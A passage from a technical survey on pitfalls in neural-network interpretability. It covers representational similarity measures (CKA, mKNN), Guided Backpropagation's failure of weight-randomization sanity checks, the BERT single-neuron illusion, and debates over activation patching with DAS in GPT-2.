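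Shi and colleagues also questioned whether Gröger and colleagues had shown that global convergence is absent. They object to calibrating the highest score over all layers. In an invented example, the best-matching layers score 0.40 and have a chance level of 0.05, but another pair of layers has a chance level of 0.30. After shuffling, the highest score will usually come from that other pair, so the threshold will be about 0.30 and the calibrated score 0.14. Calibrating the best-matching layers on their own would give 0.37. If larger models have more layers with high chance levels, calibrating the highest score can hide or even reverse a real trend. mKNN avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

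In the original LLaMA family, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. LLaMA came in only four sizes, so a correlation across them can easily change a lot. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration no longer reversed the trend. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Neither the width effect nor their objection easily explains the unbiased CKA result, because unbiased CKA has an average chance level of zero for every pair of layers, yet its trend still disappeared entirely.

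A low CKA score also doesn't prove that two networks have learned different relations. Shi and colleagues analysed an idealized case in which two models learn from the same data with different training objectives. With enough data, the models rank all distances in the same order, but a squared distance of D in one model corresponds to 2(1 − exp(−D ÷ 2t)) in the other, where t is a constant from training. This compresses large distances, so CKA stays below 1 however much data the models are trained on. Several of the theory's predictions failed on real networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

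### Agreement at finer detail

The neighbours in these studies come from a small set. Among only 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a red sports car may be some other vehicle because the set contains nothing more similar. A vision model and a language model could then have matching neighbours without having much else in common. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding more candidates. With millions of images, the closest match in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the closest match in a language model may be a caption about the same make of car.

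With k = 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 candidates to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models that shared a modality scored much higher in the same test, between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable only when Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1 percent of the collection. In a collection of a million, that means comparing the two models' nearest 10,000 items.

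Shi and colleagues replied that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because keeping k at 10 in a larger collection means comparing neighbors at much shorter distances. Koepke and colleagues would agree, and would see it as support for their argument. Vision and language models agree on broad categories but disagree about which items are closest within them, and a claim that they share one representation would need both kinds of agreement.

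It is less clear whether the agreement is still increasing. Koepke and colleagues measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests and found that recent language models did not continue the original trend, although the trend partly continued on two older measures. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend persists for newer language models if the captions contain enough information. Terse captions may explain some of the difference. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the captions, agreement rose, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models.

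### Shared computation or shared data

A score calibrated against shuffled inputs shows that two sets of activations are related, but not why. Shuffling removes every source of the relation at once, including those unrelated to what the networks learned.

Two networks can get a high similarity score because some inputs resemble each other before any network processes them. Two photographs of snowy mountains have similar pixels, so almost any network will give them similar activations. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a CKA score of 0.99 between two ResNets with random weights, against 0.95 between a pretrained ResNet and a fine-tuned one. Correcting for input similarity lowered the random pair's score to 0.43, well below the trained pair's. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the same problem in a related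 score.

Gröger and colleagues ran unrelated random networks on shared inputs, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But their inputs were random numbers, which don't fall into groups of similar items as photographs do. The experiment shows that the correction for width works, but it doesn't show what would happen with photographs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the general point that activations depend on both the model and its input data, so the model alone is unlikely to explain their alignment.

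Comparing images with captions reduces this problem considerably, since pixels and words have little in common, but doesn't quite remove it. Photographs of football matches are mostly green, and their captions tend to repeat the same words, so even crude measures of colour and vocabulary would both group football matches together to some extent. The obvious control is to repeat the comparison with random weights in both models.

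The networks may also agree because they learned from similar data. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect "overlapping internet data" to produce the match on broad categories. Learning from similar data doesn't make the agreement an artifact under the definition of real structure used here. If two networks learned from the internet that dogs are more like wolves than like trucks, and both use this, the structure is real in each of them. Such agreement is also close to what the Platonic hypothesis predicts, since Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument is about which things occur together in the data. But that argument covers only how a network positions its inputs relative to each other, not how it computes those positions or uses them afterwards.

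Two networks can arrange their inputs in the same way and still process them differently. If a Clock network and a Pizza network used the same frequency, a similarity score comparing the circles in which they arrange numbers could be nearly perfect, even though the Clock network then multiplies and the Pizza network averages.

Something similar can happen with photographs if one network recognizes lemons by their colour and another by their shape. The two features nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, so both networks will group the lemons together and CKA will be high. In an experiment described in the 2023 survey, researchers generated images that produced the same activations in one network as the original images did, but in which features no longer occurred together as usual. CKA with a second network then fell drastically, so much of the original agreement had depended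 on features that happened to occur together in the test images.

Model stitching comes closer to testing whether networks use what they share. A researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. In work that Huh and colleagues review, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together two convolutional networks, one trained to recognize objects and the other to recognize places, and the combination still performed well. This shows that the later layers of one network could work with information from the early layers of the other, which neither CKA nor mKNN can establish. But the connection is trained to make the combination work, so it may translate between two quite different representations. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks agreed functionally although their internal representations did not align.

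## Saliency maps that barely change when the network is randomized

The argument from generality works only if methods that return artifacts eventually fail on a new architecture. Guided Backpropagation, a 2014 method for drawing saliency maps, is the clearest counterexample. It produces crisp, convincing maps for many convolutional networks, but the maps look much the same when the networks have random weights.

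### From a class score back to the pixels

An image classifier gives every class a score. The plain gradient map shows how sensitive one class's score, S, is to each pixel:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A computer calculates this backward, from the score down to the pixels. At each ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero), it has to decide how much of the gradient to pass down. Let y be the number that entered the ReLU when the network processed the image, and let R be the gradient arriving from above. The two methods pass down

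- gradient map: R if y > 0, otherwise 0
- Guided Backpropagation: R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

The condition on y follows from ordinary calculus, since slightly changing a unit that was switched off doesn't affect the score. Guided Backpropagation adds the condition on R. A negative R means that raising the unit would lower the score, so the method discards evidence against the class at every layer.

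This change was attractive mainly because it made the maps look better. Plain gradient maps are usually noisy, while Guided Backpropagation maps trace the outline and texture of the object. If the usual test of a saliency map is whether a person finds it plausible, Guided Backpropagation succeeds across convolutional networks.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't depend on how the maps look. One, the model randomization test, compares the map for a trained network with the map for the same architecture with random weights. In the cascading version, they randomized the top layer, then the next one down as well, and so on to the input. They also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in the others.

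The data randomization test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares a network trained on the true labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The second network fitted more than 95 percent of its training labels, but it can only do so by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains how a network connects images to labels should therefore look different for the two networks.

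They ran the weight tests on Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomized its weights in 17 stages. They also tested a small convolutional network (CNN) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They trained these two on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing.

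Gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation maps showed no change "across all architectures and datasets", and neither did Guided GradCAM maps, which are the product of the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as relevant.

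In an example from the appendix, Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays and drew the Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then drew it again with completely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist would have seen neatly outlined bones in either map but learned nothing about how the network estimates age.

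In maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization, as expected when the picture itself is a factor in the formula. But the signs, which mark pixels as counting for or against the class, stopped matching the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that someone judging by eye would probably have missed.

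### Why the pictures survive

Adebayo and colleagues worked out what happens in a very small network with one 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU and a final sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = sum over the nine neighboring positions of a × (the matching entry of w)

where a is 1 if the filter was active at that position and 0 if it wasn't. In a flat part of the image, such as a clear sky, the filter is active everywhere or nowhere, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge it is active at some of the nine positions and inactive at others, so the value changes. The map therefore shows edges for almost any w, trained or random.

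In this tiny network the two methods give identical maps, because the final sum sends a gradient of exactly 1 to every unit, leaving no negative values to remove. The maps differ when the layer above has weights of both signs. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyzes this case in a network with many random filters.

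Take a patch of just two pixels with values (1, 0) and four filters, (2, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 3) and (−2, −3). Only the first two respond positively to the patch, so only they survive the condition on y. Their sum is (3, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch. With random filters this happens on average for any patch. If each weight has a standard deviation of c, then

average of w over all filters, counting w as 0 unless w·y > 0 = (c ÷ √(2π)) × y ÷ ‖y‖

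where y now stands for the whole patch. The filters that respond to a patch add up to a copy of it.

The plain gradient multiplies each surviving filter by a random weight from the layer above. Half of these weights are negative, so the weighted filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation removes the filters with negative weights, so the rest add up. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters the map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

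How many filters are enough depends on how many numbers each filter covers. A 7 × 7 filter on a color image covers 147. A unit in a fully connected network covers the whole image, which is 150,528 numbers for a photograph of the usual size. Nie and colleagues tried both designs with random weights, along with a third method, DeconvNet, which applies the condition on R but drops the one on y:

| Network with random weights | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
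|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer CNN | noise | noise | recognizable picture |
| The same CNN with max-pooling | noise | recognizable picture | recognizable picture |
| VGG-16, a deep CNN with max-pooling | noise | recognizable picture | recognizable picture |
| Three-layer fully connected network | noise | noise | noise |

(Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window.)

So some architectures do expose the artifact, as the argument from generality predicts, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. Somebody could have tried a dozen convolutional designs without finding a problem, and hardly anyone would choose a large fully connected network to classify photographs. Even the MLP in the 2018 tests didn't reveal the artifact. Its first layer had 2,500 units for images of only 784 pixels, which may have been enough to recover a rough picture. Researchers needed a theory of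 the artifact to identify the right architecture, and by then the tests with random weights had already revealed the artifact.

In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the early filters have learned to respond to things like edges and drop flat patches. Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 its trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background disappeared. Whether the final, fully connected layers were trained or random made almost no difference, although these layers turn the features into a decision. The map also hardly changed when they computed it for another class, or when they imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda so that the network called it a busby, a kind of fur hat.

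"No change" is therefore a slight overstatement. A Guided Backpropagation map of a trained network contains some learned information about which patches get through the convolutional filters, but very little about why the network scored one class higher than another.

### The same failure in other methods

Other methods share Guided Backpropagation's problem. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight methods that replace the gradient with a modified rule, using a small CNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Seven produced maps largely independent of the later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it passes them back through the network.

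Several of the seven pass only positive relevance from layer to layer. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and the product of many such matrices tends towards the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. For any starting vector v,

cγᵀv = (γᵀv) × c

which always points along c. The class the user asked about can change the size of the result but not its pattern.

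Suppose there are two classes and two units per layer, and each unit passes 60 percent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 percent to the other unit in that layer. After one layer, the relevance is (0.6, 0.4) for one class and (0.4, 0.6) for the other. After five layers, it is (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002). In VGG-16, one of these methods produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture containing both animals.

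Convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, but Sixt and colleagues still found a good deal of it in ResNet-50. The cause is the method's own arithmetic, so it is present whichever network the method is applied to. The earlier worked example, which used invented numbers, gave an unsound method a one in ten chance of having an artifact that passes on every architecture. That figure looks too low for this group of methods, though seven variations on one idea are much weaker evidence than seven independent cases.

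### What such a map might still be good for

Adebayo and colleagues concede that a map that ignores the weights may still depend on the architecture, and so contain information about what the architecture favors before training. A randomly initialized convolutional network can learn to remove noise from a picture using only that picture, which shows how much the architecture contributes. A map of this contribution could help someone choose between architectures.

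They add that people should use such maps only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, which excludes finding out why a trained network misdiagnosed a patient. The structure in the map is also not real structure in the sense used here, because the network didn't acquire it in training.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task may have produced the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network probably will too. The two maps can then be alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, because they often have one centered object.

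They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something an untrained one wouldn't single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name the one from a particular group of classes, which it did with about 77 percent accuracy. For this trained network, the Guided Backpropagation map concentrated on the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for one without the extra training covered both photographs.

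This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation's maps depend on training. It also fits Nie and colleagues' finding, because a network that never needs the baboon can learn filters that let less of it through. But the espresso task doesn't test whether the map depends on the class. The network had learned to disregard the second group whatever the answer was, so a map that is the same for every class could still pass. A harder test would put an espresso and a banana, both from the first group, in one image and compute a map for each class from the same network.

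Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method that doesn't depend on it. They worry more broadly that the test may be too weak. On their tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the procedure itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointing out that it unfairly favors noisy maps. One of the standard measures, the structural similarity index, contains the covariance between the two maps, which is about zero if either is noise. A method that returned random dots would therefore get an excellent score, and plain gradients are quite noisy.

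They also argue that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behavior intact, and that an accurate map should reflect this. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the layers above them, whether or not those layers are randomized. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, but one group's activations are ten times as large, and both groups feed into a unit with random weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time, according to a formula they derive. Randomizing a layer may also do little in networks with skip connections, such as ResNets and transformers, because these connections add a layer's input to its output. In a ResNet-34, the class scores after randomizing one late layer were still strongly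 correlated with the original scores.

These are serious problems for anyone who ranks methods by how fast their maps change, but they don't explain the X-ray maps or the pictures from the random VGG-16. In both cases every weight was random, so the network had no learned features for an accurate map to reflect. Binder and colleagues themselves accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect.

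Their strongest evidence for Guided Backpropagation comes from a different kind of test, in which they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its answer fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, and so did several of the methods that failed for Sixt and colleagues. This shows that the highlighted regions matter to the network. But an image classifier is likely to need edges, which blurring removes, so a method could do well on this test by highlighting edges without using any information from the network. Running an ordinary edge detector through the same test would help to check whether this explains the result.

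### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, to remove the advantage of noise. The other compares only the original network with the fully random one and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (complexity of the random network's map − complexity of the original map) ÷ complexity of the original map

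Complexity here means the entropy of the map's values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many levels. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient on this score, reversing the 2018 result.

The reversal supports Guided Backpropagation less than it seems to. In a random VGG-16, the method restores fine detail that trained filters would have removed, which could easily make the map more complex. A plain gradient map is already noisy, so it has less room to become noisier. A method could therefore score well by drawing a filtered copy of the photograph for the trained network and a complete copy for the random one.

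Hedström and colleagues also found that the maps from all ten methods they tested changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so all ten pass the yes-or-no version of the check. In absolute terms they all scored poorly, and none was consistently best across two ImageNet networks and two small ones. Meaningless random maps usually ranked low, as they should, but not always last. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, treats the randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

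### Vision transformers

Guided Backpropagation depends on ReLUs, which vision transformers mostly replace with smoother functions, so recent work on transformers has largely tested other methods. Some of these clearly respond to the weights. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), randomizing the attention layers of a small transformer destroyed the maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) redesigned the network so that its score for a class is a sum of contributions from separate image patches. The map consists of these contributions, so it has to change whenever the score does. However, the redesigned classifier is somewhat less accurate, and the method works only on networks built this way.

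Other results depend heavily on how one measures the change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the map built into a vision transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its counterpart after full randomization, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. The map appears to fail the test by that measure, but the 10 percent of patches ranked highest in each map overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

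The cosine was high because the maps are smooth and have no negative values. For two unrelated maps whose values have mean m and standard deviation s, the cosine is about

m² ÷ (m² + s²)

If s is a fifth of m, this comes to 0.96. It is the same kind of mistake as reading a CKA score without its chance level. The opposite mistake is also possible, because tiny changes in a nearly flat map could produce a low overlap between the top patches.

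The insensitivity persists in at least one newer method, SplitLRP. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests it on VGG-16 by randomizing the last three layers, and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after. Binder and colleagues would expect some similarity because the convolutional layers kept their weights, but a map that doesn't change at all can't explain what the final layers contribute.

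A map can also lose information that the underlying calculation had. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats a saliency method as a set of weighted paths from the score back to the pixels and measures the distance between two such sets. This distance distinguished trained networks from randomized ones even where the maps looked alike. In those cases the method did respond to the weights, but summing the paths at each pixel hid the response. The paper also notes that researchers now use these methods to locate circuits and steer language models, where an insensitive method could lead them to change the wrong part.

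### If the critics are right

Guided Backpropagation gives a sharp, plausible map even for an untrained convolutional network. Nie and colleagues derived this mathematically and confirmed it by experiment, and none of the critics disputes it. So even if the critics are right that Guided Backpropagation is no worse than the plain gradient, its maps are about as likely to look plausible when the network is untrained as when it is well trained.

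The recovered image is a shared artifact, like the one in the earlier worked example, so plausible maps on more convolutional networks add no support for Guided Backpropagation. Its maps on Inception, VGG and ResNet are therefore not a reason to trust it more than in 2018, though other evidence might be.

The critics' own experiments are informative even on a single architecture. Yona and Greenfeld designed their task, so they knew which half of the image mattered. Binder and colleagues altered the image and measured how the score changed. Randomizing the weights is just as easy to try on one network, and researchers have since applied the same control to methods for language models.

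The randomization test also has trouble generalizing across architectures. Skip connections preserve part of a map when the layers around them are random, so a method can look less sensitive on a ResNet than on VGG-16 even if it is no worse. Binder and colleagues suggest leaving out whatever passes through the skip connections, but they acknowledge that this kind of correction has to be tailored to each architecture and would make the test less universal.

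## Patterns that mislead in single neurons and in activation patching

Researchers call two other well-known failures interpretability illusions. One involves single neurons in BERT, and the other involves activation patching along a chosen direction. Both are harder to notice than the failure of Guided Backpropagation, because the methods read or change a trained network's activations and give different results in different parts of the network.

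### Neuron 221

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by finding the sentences in a large collection of text that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, representing each sentence as a list of 768 numbers.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs such as "Mad World". The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The top sentences from online novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Any one of these lists alone would have seemed to show clearly what the neuron responds to.

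To see how common this was, the team used four collections of text (Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and the novels) with a total of 624,712 sentences. They took the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons. They did the same for 33 random directions, ranking sentences by a random weighted mix of all 768 numbers instead of by one of them. They also drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

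| Ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top-ranked by a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

A pattern was almost six times as likely in a neuron's top sentences as in random ones, so it is decent evidence that the neuron's activation is related to something in the text. But it was no more likely for a neuron than for a random direction. As evidence that BERT uses this particular neuron to represent song titles, it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. (With samples this small, a modest difference between neurons and random directions could have gone unnoticed.)

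These "neurons" are entries in the layer's output, and no function such as a ReLU acts on them one at a time, so there was little reason to expect single entries to be special. Neurons in the middle of a layer do pass through such a function and might do better against random directions.

### Why almost any direction shows a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes of misleading patterns in single neurons: BERT places similar sentences close together, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, and people see patterns that aren't there.

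An invented example with two numbers per sentence shows how the first two causes work together. Suppose the Quora questions form a cluster about songs near (3, 1) and one about mathematics near (1, 3). Wikipedia has dated events near (2, −2) and census figures near (−2, −1). The top sentences along three directions would then be:

| Direction | Top Quora sentences | Top Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
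| (1, 0), a neuron | songs | dated events |
| (0, 1), a neuron | mathematics | census figures |
| (0.6, 0.8), neither neuron | mathematics | dated events |

Every direction has some cluster at its far end, so every direction appears to have a meaning, and the meaning changes with the text.

A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its 768 numbers, which is good evidence that the collections occupy different regions. The evidence for clustering is more indirect. The team compared the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had seen a pattern (0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010), as expected if the top sentences are mostly neighbors. Both figures are low, however, so the success of the random directions is probably better evidence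 for clustering.

Annotators also imagined some patterns. At least one of the two saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. One annotator reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set, while another reported 0.56.

Some of BERT's directions do track something across all four collections of text, although a list of ten top sentences is a poor way to find out what. The team sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7 percent of neuron–word pairs in a single collection, but the team found one for 23 to 30 percent. The trend appeared in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, far more than chance would produce across all four.

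### Another collection of text or another network

If a skeptical reader had tested the Quora result on more architectures instead of more text, the method would very likely have found clear patterns in all of them. This is an inference from the illusion's causes, since Bolukbasi and colleagues left other models to future work. The illusion needs a network that places similar sentences close together, a collection of text with distinct topics, and a person looking for patterns. Almost any good language model has the first property, whether it is a transformer, Mamba or RWKV, and the other two conditions don't depend on the network.

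The Quora sentences could even have made different architectures appear to agree. The most unusual 1 percent of them took 48 percent of all top-ten places, and several neurons peaked on the same kinds of sentence, such as those with nested quotation marks. A researcher who searched hundreds of Mamba's units for one that also peaks on questions about songs would have a good chance of finding it. The match would come from the unusual Quora sentences, but it would seem to confirm that both networks have a song-title neuron.

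Failing to find a match in Mamba would be uninformative too, since even a second training run of BERT might lack such a neuron.

Running the same network on Wikipedia showed that the label "song titles" was wrong or at least badly incomplete. The comparison with random directions showed that the neuron's pattern did not set it apart. Neither check took much effort or needed another architecture.

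### Patching along a direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues only observed activations. Activation patching changes them, so it should be a stronger test of what a network uses, but it is less reliable when a researcher patches a single direction instead of a whole layer.

Let h be the activation in the run that the researcher wants to change, h′ the activation from a run on another input, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

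h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

so h takes on the other run's value along v and keeps its own in every direction at right angles to v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, though h₁ varies with the input. They call such a direction disconnected. The entry h₂ is dormant, which means that it never varies but would change the output if it did. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

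Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 5:

| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is the mixed direction (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, entirely because of the disconnected entry h₁. Adding that amount of v changes both h₁ and the dormant entry h₂ by 2. Someone judging only by the output would conclude that v carries the input just as h₃ does, although h₂ is always zero in ordinary runs.

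To test a direction, Makelov and colleagues propose removing its disconnected part and patching along what is left. If most of the effect disappears, it depended on variation that can't affect the rest of the network.

### A layer that the task hardly needs

They looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using a task in which two people, say John and Mary, go to a store and one of them gives something away. If John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should answer Mary. Kevin Wang and co-authors had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use the signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 (the part of the layer without attention) contributes almost nothing.

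This MLP widens its input to 3,072 numbers and then uses a matrix to shrink them to 768. The matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero, so those dimensions are disconnected from the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction inside the MLP using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired. They patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model answer John. They then measured the percentage of the model's preference for Mary over John that the patch removed. A value above 100 percent means that the preference reversed on average.

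| Place | DAS direction | Disconnected part removed | Everything at that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Running total after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in Mary, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the preference for Mary. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect when patched alone. In the running total, removing the disconnected part made little difference. Every direction there is connected to something later in the model, so here the team treated only what three of the name-copying heads read as connected. They regard the direction in the running total as a success for DAS.

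They found a more extreme version in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. Patching along a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to ROME, a method for editing facts by changing one layer's weights. Other researchers had been puzzled that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. It could do so by activating a dormant direction, which doesn't require the layer to store the fact.

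### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in nearly every MLP between two components that share a feature through the residual stream.

The MLP must contain a direction that changes what the later component reads. It always does, because the shrinking matrix can produce any list of 768 numbers. The MLP must also contain a disconnected direction that varies with the feature. The running total carries the feature into the MLP's input, and in every layer of GPT-2 Small but the earliest, the MLP's nonlinear function mostly preserved the geometry of that input, even within the disconnected dimensions. A mix of the two directions then behaves like the mix of h₁ and h₂.

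Neither ingredient depends on what the MLP has learned. In one experiment, the team replaced the weights of the layer 8 MLP with random ones, trained a direction on the resulting activations, and added its effect to the real MLP's output. The effect was even larger than before. The attention heads on either side kept their trained weights, so the direction still relied on structure that the network had learned elsewhere. But the MLP's own training was clearly unnecessary. (Sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction have their own problems with random weights.)

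### An illusion or a fact about geometry

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), DAS's developers agree that these directions are common. They reject the word "illusion" because they see the directions as real features of the geometry of the network's activations.

They show that the proposed test can reject a good direction. The toy network's output is 2h₂ + h₃, so changes along h₁ or (0, −1, 2) don't affect it. Removing those components from the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues presented as genuine. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory mix reaches 2.6, so it does better on the test than h₃.

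The numbers depend on whether the leftover vector, which is shorter than 1, is stretched to length 1 before patching, as the original code does. Stretching it brings the output for h₃ back to 5, though Wu and colleagues thought it would make the result even worse. It does the same for the mix, so the test then accepts both. With or without this stretching, the test can't single out the illusory direction. The toy network is an unusually hard case for the test because its output depends on only one direction, whereas GPT-2's MLP passes on 768.

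They also object to the evidence from GPT-2 Small. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. A preference can also fall by half without mattering, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example isn't typical of this task. The model favors Mary by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7 percent of the preference (measured in log odds) lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components contribute to the signal, so no one of them should be expected to reverse the answer alone.

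The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so training may have produced a direction that only returns the other sentence's answer. But if so, both sides have reason to distrust that direction as evidence of where GPT-2 XL stores the fact.

Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues still disagree about what counts as part of the mechanism. The toy network can be described as computing x − x + x, in which case it copies its input in two ways and the mixed direction is one of them. Wu and colleagues accept such alternatives because interventions on the data may fit several correct descriptions and linear algebra has no preferred set of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one, and that GPT-2's MLP could contain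 two meaningful signals that always cancel. They think such cancellation is unlikely because it would have to happen in almost every MLP along the path, even one with random weights.

Makelov and colleagues have the better case when they argue that GPT-2's layer 8 MLP did not learn to carry the position of the name. The dormant direction isn't real structure, because the network didn't learn it in training and doesn't use it in ordinary runs. The patching result is still good evidence that intervening in this MLP can influence the model's answer.

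### Replications in larger transformers

Two studies from 2026 looked for related effects in newer models. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, asked why a direction found by DAS often changes the output more than the whole activation does. Let Δ = h′ − h be the difference between the two runs, and let w be the gradient of the output, meaning how strongly it responds to each entry of h. For small changes,

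effect of patching along v = (w·v)(v·Δ)

effect of patching everything = w·Δ

largest effect of any single direction = ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

Patching the best single direction raises the output more than patching everything, unless w and Δ point in exactly the same direction. In the toy network, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4). Patching everything raises the output by 4, to the correct answer of 5, but patching the best single direction raises it by about 8.3. Even when patching everything has no effect (w·Δ = 0), patching the best direction raises the output by half of ‖w‖‖Δ‖. Makelov and colleagues described this situation.

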